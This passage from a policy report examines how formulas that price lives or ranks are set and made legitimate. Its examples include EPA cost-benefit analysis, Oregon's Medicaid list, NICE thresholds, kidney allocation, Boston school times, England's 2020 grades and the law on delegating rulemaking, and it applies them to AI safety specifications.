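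The missing numbers could have been large. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reported that the analysis for a stricter 2024 proposal had estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million. That is several times the largest saving in the 2026 analysis, though it does not estimate the benefits given up under the weaker final rule. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026) reported that the agency had claimed under Biden that each dollar spent on reducing fine particles could bring as much as $77 in health benefits. An EPA spokeswoman insisted that the agency still considered and valued health. The law professor Richard Revesz replied, in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), that officials can more easily ignore benefits that have no dollar figure.

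Presidents and their appointees made all of these changes, from 1981 to 2026. Voters can replace a president, which gives the changes some democratic authorization, but an election decides many issues at once and few voters know what a discount rate is. The written method helped critics. Resources for the Future, a research institute, disputed the EPA's reasons in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, and its researchers could still calculate what the EPA had stopped calculating. In *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, they estimated that the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants would add about $780 billion to the benefits the country forgoes. The EPA had no duty to adopt such estimates. Jeff Holmstead, a former head of its air office, explained in comments published by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), that the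 courts expect the agency to consider costs and benefits but have not told it how.

### Whether a life should have a price

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw regulatory review under President Barack Obama, has defended cost-benefit analysis in several books, including *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018). He argues that people fear vivid dangers and neglect dull ones, so a government that follows public alarm spends heavily on small risks while people die from larger ones. If one program saves a life for $1 million and another for $100 million, moving $100 million from the second program to the first saves 99 more lives. Publishing the costs and benefits also makes it harder for an industry or a campaign group to obtain a rule that helps only itself. Sunstein defends putting a price on lives by arguing that people already trade money for safety when they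 choose a job or a car, and that a government that ignores those choices makes people pay more for protection than it is worth to them.

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, reject this reasoning in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that a worker who takes a dangerous job because she can find no other has not revealed what her life is worth to her. Even if she had, the pay she accepts for a risk she chooses would be a poor guide to the risks a factory may impose on her without asking. They also object to discounting, which at 7% a year counts 100 deaths in 50 years' time as about three deaths today. They add that effects without a price tend to be left out of the analysis in practice, and that its technical language keeps ordinary people out of decisions about their own safety.

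The history of leaded gasoline partly supports both sides. In a later paper with Rachel Massey, Ackerman and Heinzerling argued that cost-benefit analysis would not have supported the first American limits on lead in the 1970s, because researchers could not yet quantify most of the harm. By 1985 they could, partly because the first limits had produced data on what happened when lead levels fell. The EPA then showed that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead far exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration, which was generally hostile to regulation, went ahead with the reduction. The method therefore seems least reliable when a technology is new and there is little evidence of harm, as is the case for most advanced AI systems.

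The EPA's 2026 decision suits neither critics nor defenders of cost-benefit analysis. Ackerman and Heinzerling wanted officials to stop putting a price on health, but the agency kept pricing compliance, so their warning about unpriced effects applies even more to the new method than to the old one. Sunstein's claim that cost-benefit analysis restrains interest groups holds only if someone makes officials count both costs and benefits.

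Both books are mainly about whether the method gives good answers. The method's claim to authority is weaker than its claim to accuracy. Cost-benefit analysis tests whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but it does not require them to do so. Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity rule would have required actual compensation, or at least actual agreement.

### Oregon's list

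In 1989 Oregon's legislature decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more people by covering fewer treatments. It appointed a commission to rank the treatments, but would itself decide how far down the list to fund. The commission drew on public meetings, which attracted many health workers and few people on Medicaid. It also asked about 1,000 residents by telephone how bad they considered various symptoms and disabilities. A computer then ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, largely by cost per QALY.

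The first computed list, in May 1990, ranked tooth caps just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal if untreated. David Hadorn, a physician, set out the arithmetic the following year. A cap cost about $38 and produced about a third of a QALY, while the surgery cost about $4,000 and produced about 34 QALYs. Both came to just under $120 per QALY, so the formula rated them almost equally. Hadorn thought the ranking conflicted with the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death even when the same money would do more good in small amounts elsewhere.

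The commissioners abandoned the list. They sorted treatments into 17 categories, with those that prevent death and restore full health at the top, and then moved individual items by hand where the order looked wrong. Cost per QALY had little influence on the new list of 709 items. The correction was sensible, but it made the ranking harder to check, because nobody outside the commission could reproduce its members' judgments.

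Oregon also needed federal approval. In August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it, saying the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act because it relied in part on survey answers that rated life with a disability as worth less. Oregon removed those ratings, the Clinton administration approved a revised plan with conditions in March 1993, and coverage began in 1994.

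Congress later restricted the use of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage, and puts a similar ban on a research institute that the act created. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars officials negotiating Medicare drug prices from using research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending anyone else's. These rights floors are narrow. Researchers may still calculate QALYs, and insurers still refuse treatments, often for reasons that patients find harder to examine than a formula.

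### England's threshold

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body, advises whether the National Health Service (NHS) in England should routinely pay for new medicines. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) says that NICE began in 1999 with no explicit threshold. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, based on what its committees had already been accepting rather than on a vote or a theory. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a drug should normally cost less than £20,000 per QALY, and that if it costs between £20,000 and £30,000, a committee also considers how uncertain the evidence is and how innovative the drug is.

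Because the NHS has a limited budget, every drug approval takes money from something else. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained one QALY for roughly every £13,000 of additional spending. If they were right, funding a drug that costs £26,000 per QALY takes two QALYs from other patients, who can't be identified, for each one it provides.

From 2002, NICE consulted a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public, who heard from experts and discussed moral questions such as whether a patient's age should matter. In 2006 most of its members favored some form of the rule of rescue. NICE declined to adopt one, explaining that other people might then go without care they needed. In 2008 NICE asked the Council when committees should depart from the threshold, but it never let the Council set the threshold.

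The first change to the range came from a trade negotiation. In December 2025 the UK agreed to spend more on new medicines, and in return the US promised not to impose tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for three years (Cooban, 2026, *UK-US pharma deal could lead to nearly 230,000 unnecessary deaths in England*). Ministers proposed raising the range to £25,000–£35,000. Only NICE's board could do that, so ministers took the power themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care argued that a figure with such wide effects should be under "democratic control and accountability", and that NICE could not take trade or investment into account.

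If acceptable cost is a value choice, an appointed board that had turned its own past decisions into a rule had no obvious right to fix the figure for 22 years. NICE agreed that the elected government should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service.

The procedure was less convincing. The government announced the deal on December 1 and opened a consultation on the power it needed for the deal on December 9. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses, 76% of which opposed a plan to remove NICE's duty to consult on changes that ministers ordered. The government went ahead without substantive changes to its proposals, arguing that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to ministers.

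Another result from the same consultation shows how a total can mislead. Of the respondents, 57% disagreed that the new power should cover only the threshold, but only their written comments showed that they disagreed for opposing reasons. Many opposed giving ministers any power at all, while others, especially businesses, wanted ministers to have more.

Parliament did not have to approve the change, because ministers used the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House rejects them, according to the UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). A House of Lords committee drew special attention to the regulations, and 38 members of the Commons signed a motion to annul them, according to UK Parliament's *Health and Social Care* (2026). A minister confirmed that the higher range was in use by mid-April, as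 recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Treatments* (2026). Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026) reports that two campaign groups then asked a court to review the change.

The gains are easier to see than the losses. NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expected the new range to add three to five. In *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (UK government, 2026), ministers credited the change with nine more approvals since April. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate from the industry's trade body. Bangor University (2026) published a critique predicting less money for existing services and, above all, for prevention. An analysis in the *British Medical Journal* that Cooban describes put the cost of the whole trade deal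 at £45 billion by the end of 2036, with 229,000 extra deaths if the NHS had to find the money from other services. That projection covers much more than the threshold and assumes the government provides no new funds. Whatever the size of the losses, no minister has to explain the trade-off to any identifiable patient.

### From advice to command

Oregon's health scores looked like data, but they contained value judgments that came to light when the federal government asked who had supplied the scores. The inputs to an AI safety specification could hide values in the same way. A cap on deaths also puts an implicit price on life. In the grid example, the region sets such a price if it accepts extra deaths to avoid longer power cuts. Cost-benefit analysis at least makes the price explicit, so people can compare it with the prices implied by other decisions.

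The comparison is weakest in how the result of the calculation is used. American agencies use cost-benefit analysis to inform a decision, and the 1993 order lets them choose an approach with lower net benefits where a statute requires it. Oregon's commissioners changed the ranking their computer produced. NICE's recommendations are closer to commands, because the NHS must fund what it recommends, normally within three months, but a committee of people still makes the recommendation. Formulas that rank patients for donated kidneys leave less room for judgment. A verified machine would leave none beyond the exceptions written into its specification. If Oregon's first list had been a specification, the machine would have ranked the tooth cap above the surgery, and the verifier would have certified that the ranking met the specification.

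Defenders of binding specifications can answer that discretion also allowed the EPA to leave health benefits out of its totals. This is a reasonable point, but the EPA used a different kind of discretion from Oregon's. Oregon's commissioners moved particular treatments whose rank made no sense, while the EPA changed what counts in every future rule on these pollutants. A specification could allow exceptions in particular cases and still make the formula hard to change, for example by requiring a published reason and a vote in the legislature before anyone alters a threshold. With majority support, Trump's order on Circular A-4 and the British change could still have gone through, but legislators would have been accountable for the new numbers.

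A vote is needed more with machines because a new number takes effect faster. American agencies apply a revised circular one rule at a time, over years, and NICE applies its new range as each appraisal reaches a committee, whereas an operator could send a revised cap to every controller in a country overnight. The results are also harder to check, because a grid controller could make about 1,600 decisions before anyone reviewed them. Oregon's commissioners found their mistake by reading a list of about that many lines before it applied to any patient.

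## Case studies of public algorithms that were accepted, changed or withdrawn

In three cases more recent than Oregon's list, formulas determined who got a donated kidney, what time children started school and which exam grades pupils received. The kidney formula is still in use, with amendments. Officials dropped the school schedule and the exam grades within 16 days of people learning the results.

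### US kidney allocation

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 called for a computer system to match donated organs with patients by medical criteria. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules, and its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of its board's seats for patients, donors and their families. By 2003 its kidney formula relied mainly on waiting time, and the board ordered a review. Under the formula, an elderly patient might receive a kidney that could have served a young patient for decades, while the young patient received one from an old donor and later needed another.

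The first idea was to maximize "life years from transplant" (LYFT). Suppose a 30-year-old would live 20 years on dialysis and 35 years with a certain kidney, while a 65-year-old would live six years on dialysis and 12 with the same kidney. The younger patient would gain 15 years and the older one six, so the younger patient would get the kidney, even if the older one had waited much longer.

*Voices in the Code*, by David Robinson, who studies how governments use software, describes what happened next. In a recorded talk, Robinson and Rosenblat discuss a public forum in Dallas in February 2007. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected there that LYFT would punish him for having looked after his kidneys until middle age. A separate organization that analyzes transplant data had simulated the proposal and found that the share of kidneys going to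 people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. Robinson says the network then gave up on ranking patients purely by benefit.

OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) gives a more technical reason. Hospitals had complained that a patient's priority under LYFT could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so they would not know whom to keep ready for surgery. Both accounts may be true, but the official one makes it doubtful that fairness was the only reason. The network also considered favoring patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped the idea after advice that it might violate age discrimination law.

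The network's kidney committee ran more than 50 simulations in all. Its chair presented five designs to the board (Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*):

| Design | Extra years of life gained annually | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
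| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

The board chose longevity matching in June 2013, and the policy took effect on December 4, 2014. The best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of adults likely to live longest after a transplant, with exceptions for children and patients who are very hard to match. The committee estimates longevity from age, years on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. Waiting time is still the main factor in who gets the other kidneys.

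By these projections, the network gave up 17,414 years of life annually compared with LYFT. Someone who judges rules only by their results, as Arneson does, would want a strong reason for that. One reason is that the predictions were weak. The longevity score correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer about 69% of the time, and using every available medical factor would raise this only to about 71%. That is accurate enough to sort patients into two broad groups but is a poor basis for ranking them individually.

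Public comments on the 2012 proposal changed some details, such as which kidneys require a patient's special consent, but the committee did not treat them as votes. Eight commenters and two regions opposed giving patients credit for time on dialysis before they joined the waiting list. The committee kept the credit because removing it would have hurt minority patients, who often joined late. Robinson describes the result as "earned, mutual acquiescence" rather than consensus, and says the long process had partly worn people down.

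Robinson found that participants in the decade of debate hardly discussed the boundaries of the zones within which organs were first offered, although these boundaries affected a patient's chances more than any other factor that was not supposed to matter. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued because a lung from a nearby donor in New Jersey could go to someone farther away. Within days, the network replaced the lung zones with circles around donors' hospitals. A proposal to remove the zones from kidney allocation reached the board in 2019 (Castro (2019), in *Elimination of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy*).

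Another problem was how hospitals estimated kidney function, one of the inputs. They had used an equation that adjusted for race, which made Black patients look healthier and delayed the start of their waiting time. In 2023 the network required hospitals to restore the lost time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a study in which 21,119 patients had received a median credit of 1.7 years by June 2025. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients and no significant change among others. The correction seems to have worked, but it came eight years after the new formula took effect.

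### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's school district wanted high schools to start later, because research suggested that teenagers would sleep more and do better. It also wanted to get younger children home earlier and hold down the cost of buses. The district surveyed families and staff about their preferred times, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a program to search for the best schedule. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), the plan would raise the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to over 94% and cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%.

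The School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, approved the plan unanimously on December 6. The next evening, families saw the list of new times for 105 of the city's 125 schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) described the family of a three-year-old whose school would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Many other families faced a start two hours earlier, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*. Earlier finishing times also meant parents would have to pay for more after-school care.

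The local blogger adamg (2017) reported in *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* that a petition against the change had more than 5,300 signatures by December 11. According to a news report reposted by the parents' group QUEST, one mother told officials, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the schedule as the most equitable one systemwide, while the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said it would disproportionately harm families of color. Both could be right, since a schedule can spread late starts evenly and still do the most harm to parents who can't change their working hours.

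Chang withdrew the plan on December 22, writing that it had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended (GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017)). A newspaper column that day argued that people should not blame the algorithm for doing what officials had asked. This is fair, because officials had decided to keep bus costs down, which is why the younger children had to start so early. The targets they announced also counted how many students had good or bad start times, not how much each family's schedule would change.

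The district kept the same MIT team's program for planning bus routes. Route changes can also inconvenience families, but seldom by two hours. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the program cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017 and that the district used it for a second year.

### England's 2020 exam grades

When ministers cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, they told Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to keep the national spread of grades similar to earlier years. For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's model predicted each school's spread of grades from the school's recent results and its pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

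Suppose teachers at a school proposed A grades for five of its 20 chemistry pupils, but the model predicted only two. The two pupils ranked highest would get As, and the third would get a B or lower, however good her work had been. The model had too little data on small classes, so it relied more on teachers' judgment for them.

Ofqual's public consultation received over 12,000 responses, almost 4,000 of them from teachers, and several teachers' unions publicly supported the grading model, according to the Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020). But pupils could not see how the model would affect them until results day, August 13. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that it had lowered 39.1% of the grades teachers had given and raised only about 2%.

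Ofqual had a reasonable defense. Without the model, 37.7% of grades would have been A or A*, the highest grade, which the regulator called "implausibly high" (Schools Week, *A-level results 2020*, 2020). That would have been unfair to pupils from other years who competed for the same places and jobs. The Department for Education added that the model had affected all social classes about equally. Even if it had, equal average effects would not help an outstanding pupil whose school had poor results in the past. She could appeal using a mock exam result or sit the real exam in the autumn, but by then it would probably be too late to start university that year.

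On August 17, four days after publishing the results, the authorities announced that each pupil would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's (Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020)). Scotland had already abandoned its calculated grades after moderation lowered about a quarter of the results for its main school-leaving exam.

### Why the outcomes differed

The difference may lie in when people learned how an algorithm would affect them. While the transplant formula was still a proposal, Grawe could see from a simulation how people his age would fare under it. Boston's parents and England's pupils commented on general aims, such as later starts for teenagers or grades in line with earlier years, and found out what those aims meant for them only after officials had decided. The amount of consultation does not explain the difference, since Ofqual received over 12,000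 responses and the transplant network's 2012 proposal drew just 16 comments on the longevity score. If timing is the explanation, public support for the aims of a safety specification is weak evidence that people will accept the distribution of risk that follows from it.

The reasons officials could give individuals also differed. They could tell a kidney patient that someone else had spent longer on dialysis or was harder to match. A pupil in England heard that earlier pupils at her school had done badly, which helps predict grades but has nothing to do with her work. Yet a formula can stay in use even when the reason behind it is poor. The kidney zones disadvantaged some patients because of where they lived, and the 2014 reform kept the zones. Few patients could have spotted the problem, since the rules ran to about five single-spaced pages.

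The transplant network also had a committee that could amend one part of the formula without changing the rest. Boston's schools shared buses, so restoring one school's old hours could disrupt several others, and the district dropped the whole schedule. Ofqual had to produce every grade in a single summer, which left no time for a second version of its model.

A simpler explanation is that people accept any rule that leaves them no worse off. This fits the final settlement in England, where no pupil received less than her teachers had proposed. But the kidney formula was accepted even though candidates over 55, who made up 46% of adults on the waiting list, could not qualify for priority for the best kidneys. They lost less than they would have under LYFT, and their losses were hard to see. A patient who dies waiting cannot know whether the old rule would have saved her, whereas any parent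 in Boston could read the school's new opening time. People may therefore tolerate a loss because they cannot trace it to the formula, which is worrying when the loss is a small increase in the risk of death.

Whether people are "no worse off" also depends on what their outcome is compared with. The share of top A-level grades in England rose by 2.4 percentage points in 2020 even with the model, so pupils as a group did better than the year before. But pupils compared their results with the grades their teachers had given them. The disagreement point in a bargain raises the same problem, because whoever sets that baseline decides who counts as having lost.

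Withdrawal was also much easier in Boston and England. Boston's school district could keep its old hours, though most secondary students would still start early, and ministers in England already had the teachers' grades. No kidney allocation rule can satisfy everyone, because each kidney goes to one person. Kidney patients are also ill and scattered across a large country, so the lack of mass protest is weak evidence that they approve. Some never reach the waiting list. In Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson explains that regulators can close transplant centers with poor survival rates, which gives surgeons a reason to turn away patients who have nobody to care for them at home.

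Three cases can suggest such mechanisms, but they cannot show how often people accept formulas or which of these differences mattered most. The selection is also skewed, because formulas that nobody noticed rarely become case studies. Robinson took up the kidney system after his students looked for an algorithm that officials had governed relatively well, while the Boston and England cases became famous because their formulas failed. Patients also do not reject maximizing benefit everywhere. In 2018 the UK began offering livers to the patients predicted to gain most from them, although AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* questions whether that formula is fair to younger patients.

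### The lung score in 2026

In 2023 the transplant network began ranking lung patients by a single score that adds up points for several criteria. Organ agencies then offered more lungs out of the score's order, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2026), the federal agency that oversees the network. Concern about such offers had spread beyond lungs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says that the agency told the network to pause work on related scores until it had corrected the problem. The network had been designing one for kidneys.

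In 2026 the network's board changed the lung score by emergency action. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to the authorities on February 24, asking them to clarify recent changes to the score. The network also invited public comments until July 3 on proposals to place lungs more efficiently and improve compliance.

The case supports the idea that a body with power to amend a formula can keep it in use when problems arise, but it also shows that quick amendments can leave the people affected asking what has changed. The problems began with the professionals who applied the score, not with a public protest. They could offer lungs out of the order the score set, perhaps sometimes to stop a lung going to waste while one hospital after another declined it, and perhaps sometimes for worse reasons. A verified system that allowed no offers out of order would have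 prevented any favoritism, but the network would also have lost an early sign that the score was not working in practice.

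## Law on who may make binding rules

The transplant network that changed the lung score is a private body, and its rules matter because a federal statute created its role and placed it under a government department. Most private agreements have no such backing, so an agreement between the grid company and a residents' association can bind the whole region only if a public authority gives it legal force. The main ways of doing this differ in who signs, what reasons they must give and what a court can review.

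| Route | Who signs | Reasons owed | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in ordinary rulemaking | A public agency | An explanation, with answers to significant comments | The agency's power and its reasons |
| Negotiated rulemaking | The agency, after a committee agrees on a draft | The same | The same, with no extra deference |
| Technical standard in EU law | A standards body, then the European Commission | The Commission must justify its decision, but the standards body owes the public no reasons | The standard's meaning and the Commission's decision |
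| Safe harbor with private verifiers | A verifier, under a statute | Whatever the statute requires of the verifier | Whether the company earned the protection |
| Voluntary accord | Company executives | None | Very little, unless a company misleads people about its compliance |

A specification can be lawful and still lack legitimacy, since a legislature may authorize a bad procedure. But courts have dealt with private parties who make rules for others for almost a century, and the courts' objections are often moral as well as technical.

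### Private bargains under the US Constitution

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Congress may delegate rule-making if the statute contains what the Supreme Court in 1928 called an "intelligible principle" to guide the recipient. This restriction is weak, and the Court has struck down statutes for breaking it in only two cases, both in 1935. The Court would very probably uphold a law telling an agency to set a limit on deaths that "protects the public at reasonable cost".

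Courts are stricter when the power goes to private parties. A 1935 statute tried to end cutthroat competition in coal mining by having the industry bargain. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half its miners agreed on maximum working hours, those hours bound every mine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let some companies regulate others whose interests were often opposed to theirs. The case is a problem for anyone who wants a bargaining solution to bind the public. The coal agreement needed broad support from both owners and workers, but it bound producers who had not accepted it, and no public official had to approve it.

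Congress rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, which a public commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). A year earlier, in *Currin v. Wallace*, it had upheld a law under which compulsory tobacco inspection began at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting approved. Congress had set the terms of inspection, so the growers decided only whether it took effect. By analogy, a legislature could probably let residents vote on whether to switch on a controller whose specification an agency has already approved. Letting two-thirds of the country's grid companies write the specification would be much closer to the first coal law.

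*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) comes closest to an aggregation formula. American phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private nonprofit company forecasts how much the fund will need. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides that figure by the companies' expected revenue to find the percentage of revenue each must pay. If the fund needed $2 billion and the companies expected $6 billion in revenue, each would pay a third.

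The challengers argued that the private company was really setting the charge. The Court disagreed, by six votes to three, because the FCC could revise the company's forecasts and remained responsible for the result. An appeals court had given the power to revise less weight, since the FCC hardly ever used it and the figures took effect if the FCC did nothing for 14 days. The three dissenters objected instead that Congress had set no real limit on how much money the fund could raise.

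A private team could therefore run an aggregation formula for an agency, as long as the agency could reject both the inputs and the output. This protection is limited, because an official might satisfy the Constitution by approving whatever the formula produces, and residents would not know whether anyone accountable to them had considered the result.

### Whether "the parties agreed" is a reason

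A federal agency that adopts a specification must normally follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the significant ones and explain its final rule. People harmed by the rule can usually ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The leading case on this test is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that carmakers would mostly install belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court overturned the decision because the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead. Under this ruling, an agency must consider obvious alternatives, rely only on factors that Congress allowed, and explain how the facts support its choice.

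Suppose an agency adopts the limit of six deaths a year, and its only stated reason is that Gauthier's formula selected it. A bereaved family's lawyer could ask why the options included four and six deaths but not five, why the disagreement point was 12 deaths, and why the company's savings counted at all. The agency's stated reason would not answer these questions. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's use of a general air pollution model for a chemical that did not behave as the model assumed. A court could likewise ask why a bargaining model suits a decision about deaths.

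Some statutes would rule out the formula. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act does not let the EPA consider costs when it sets national limits on air pollution. Gauthier's formula counts the company's savings in the same way as the residents' safety, so a limit chosen with it under such a statute would be unlawful, even if both sides were happy with it.

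The parties' agreement is a better reason for some purposes than for others. If the company accepts a limit of six, that is good evidence that it can build a controller that meets it. If many different groups sign, the agency has probably heard the main objections. The agency can also use the agreement to choose among limits that the evidence supports equally well. Courts do not expect an agency to prove that six is better than 5.9, and in *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001) an appeals court said it would generally overturn a line of this kind only if it was patently unreasonable. If the engineering evidence and the statute support anything from five to seven, a court would probably accept the agreement as a reason for choosing six, but would be much less likely to accept it as a reason for choosing nine.

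Courts have also become less willing to let agencies decide how far their own powers extend. For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If a law requires "acceptable" risk, a judge will decide whether the agency may use a bargain to determine what is acceptable. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the judge then checks only whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A bargained specification is therefore more likely to survive in court if the statute names the bargaining procedure.

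### Bargaining inside an agency

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 sets out how a US federal agency can negotiate a proposed rule with the interests it would affect. The agency first considers whether the rule would significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests, and whether they are likely to agree. It publicly announces the committee, and anyone who feels unrepresented can apply to join. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, including at least one from the agency, and a neutral facilitator runs the meetings. The committee seeks consensus, which means unanimity among the interests represented unless the members choose another definition. If they reach it, the agency uses the agreed text as its proposed rule, as far as its legal duties allow. It then takes public comments and gives reasons for the final rule, as in ordinary rulemaking.

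The committee's agreement therefore has no legal force of its own, and the act bars courts from giving a negotiated rule more deference than any other rule. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), companies that service student loans complained that an official had promised to follow any consensus and that the Department of Education had then departed from it. Judge Richard Posner wrote that such a promise would be "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated" and refused to enforce it.

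Supporters expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits. Many of them believed a widely repeated claim that 80% of the EPA's rules ended up in court. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested these expectations in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) and found that the EPA's negotiated rules took almost three years on average, about as long as its other rules. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of the agency's significant rules overall, so the 80% figure was also wrong. Coglianese argued that negotiation creates new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat, what the agreement means and whether the agency has kept to it.

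Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop negotiated rulemaking, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had grouped committees that reached full agreement with committees that did not, and had blamed negotiation for delays that the agency caused afterwards. He also thought many of the lawsuits were minor and ended without changing the rule. These are fair criticisms of a comparison based on 12 rules, where two fewer lawsuits would have cut the litigation rate from a half to a third. But agencies chose negotiation for rules on which they expected agreement, which should have made negotiation look better than it was. The evidence gives little reason to think a bargained specification would take less time or face fewer challenges.

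The evidence on satisfaction is more favorable to negotiation. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) interviewed participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the final rule and reported learning more, but they also complained more about the time and effort. Jody Freeman and Langbein used these interviews to argue that negotiation brings a "legitimacy benefit". In this report's terms, the interviews measured perceived legitimacy, and only among people who had taken part, not among others the rules might affect, such as people living near a refinery.

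The EPA's rules for cleaner gasoline show how an agency can depart from an agreement after everyone has signed it. In 1991 oil companies, environmental groups, states and other interests agreed on an outline of the rules. Ethanol producers then complained that it would hurt their sales, and shortly before the 1992 election President George H. W. Bush announced changes in their favor. The EPA later required that part of the oxygen-rich additives in the fuel come from renewable sources, chiefly ethanol. The oil industry sued, and in 1995 an appeals court struck down the requirement because the Clean Air Act gave the EPA no power to impose it. An agency that is free to depart from a bargain can thus help a favored industry as easily as the people the bargain left out. The signatories got a remedy in this case because the agency had exceeded its statute, not because it had broken the agreement.

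### European standards

The European limit on delegation also comes from a dispute about a levy. In the 1950s the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal. These bodies charged steelmakers the levy and estimated what a company owed if it did not report its purchases. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a bill, which the Court of Justice annulled in 1958.

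Under the resulting Meroni doctrine, a public authority may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it can supervise, but not wide discretion over policy. The Court also objected that the two bodies escaped duties that would have bound the executive, such as the duty to give reasons, and that the executive had adopted their figures without being able to add anything. The FCC, by contrast, could revise the forecasts it received. In 2014 the Court allowed an EU financial regulator to ban some trades in an emergency, but only because the legislation defined the regulator's powers precisely. Running a bargaining formula on inputs fixed by law might count as an executive task, but choosing the disagreement point probably would not.

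Harmonized standards largely avoid this doctrine because they are formally voluntary. The European Commission requests a standard, and private bodies write it. These are usually CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards organizations. The Commission then checks the text and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that follows such a standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets those requirements. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is easier.

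Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no number, which could leave that judgment to the standards bodies. If a harmonized standard contained a societal risk curve, a technical committee would have decided how much risk is acceptable, a question the legislature left open. A standard that required each company to set its own threshold and record its reasons would leave the decision to the companies.

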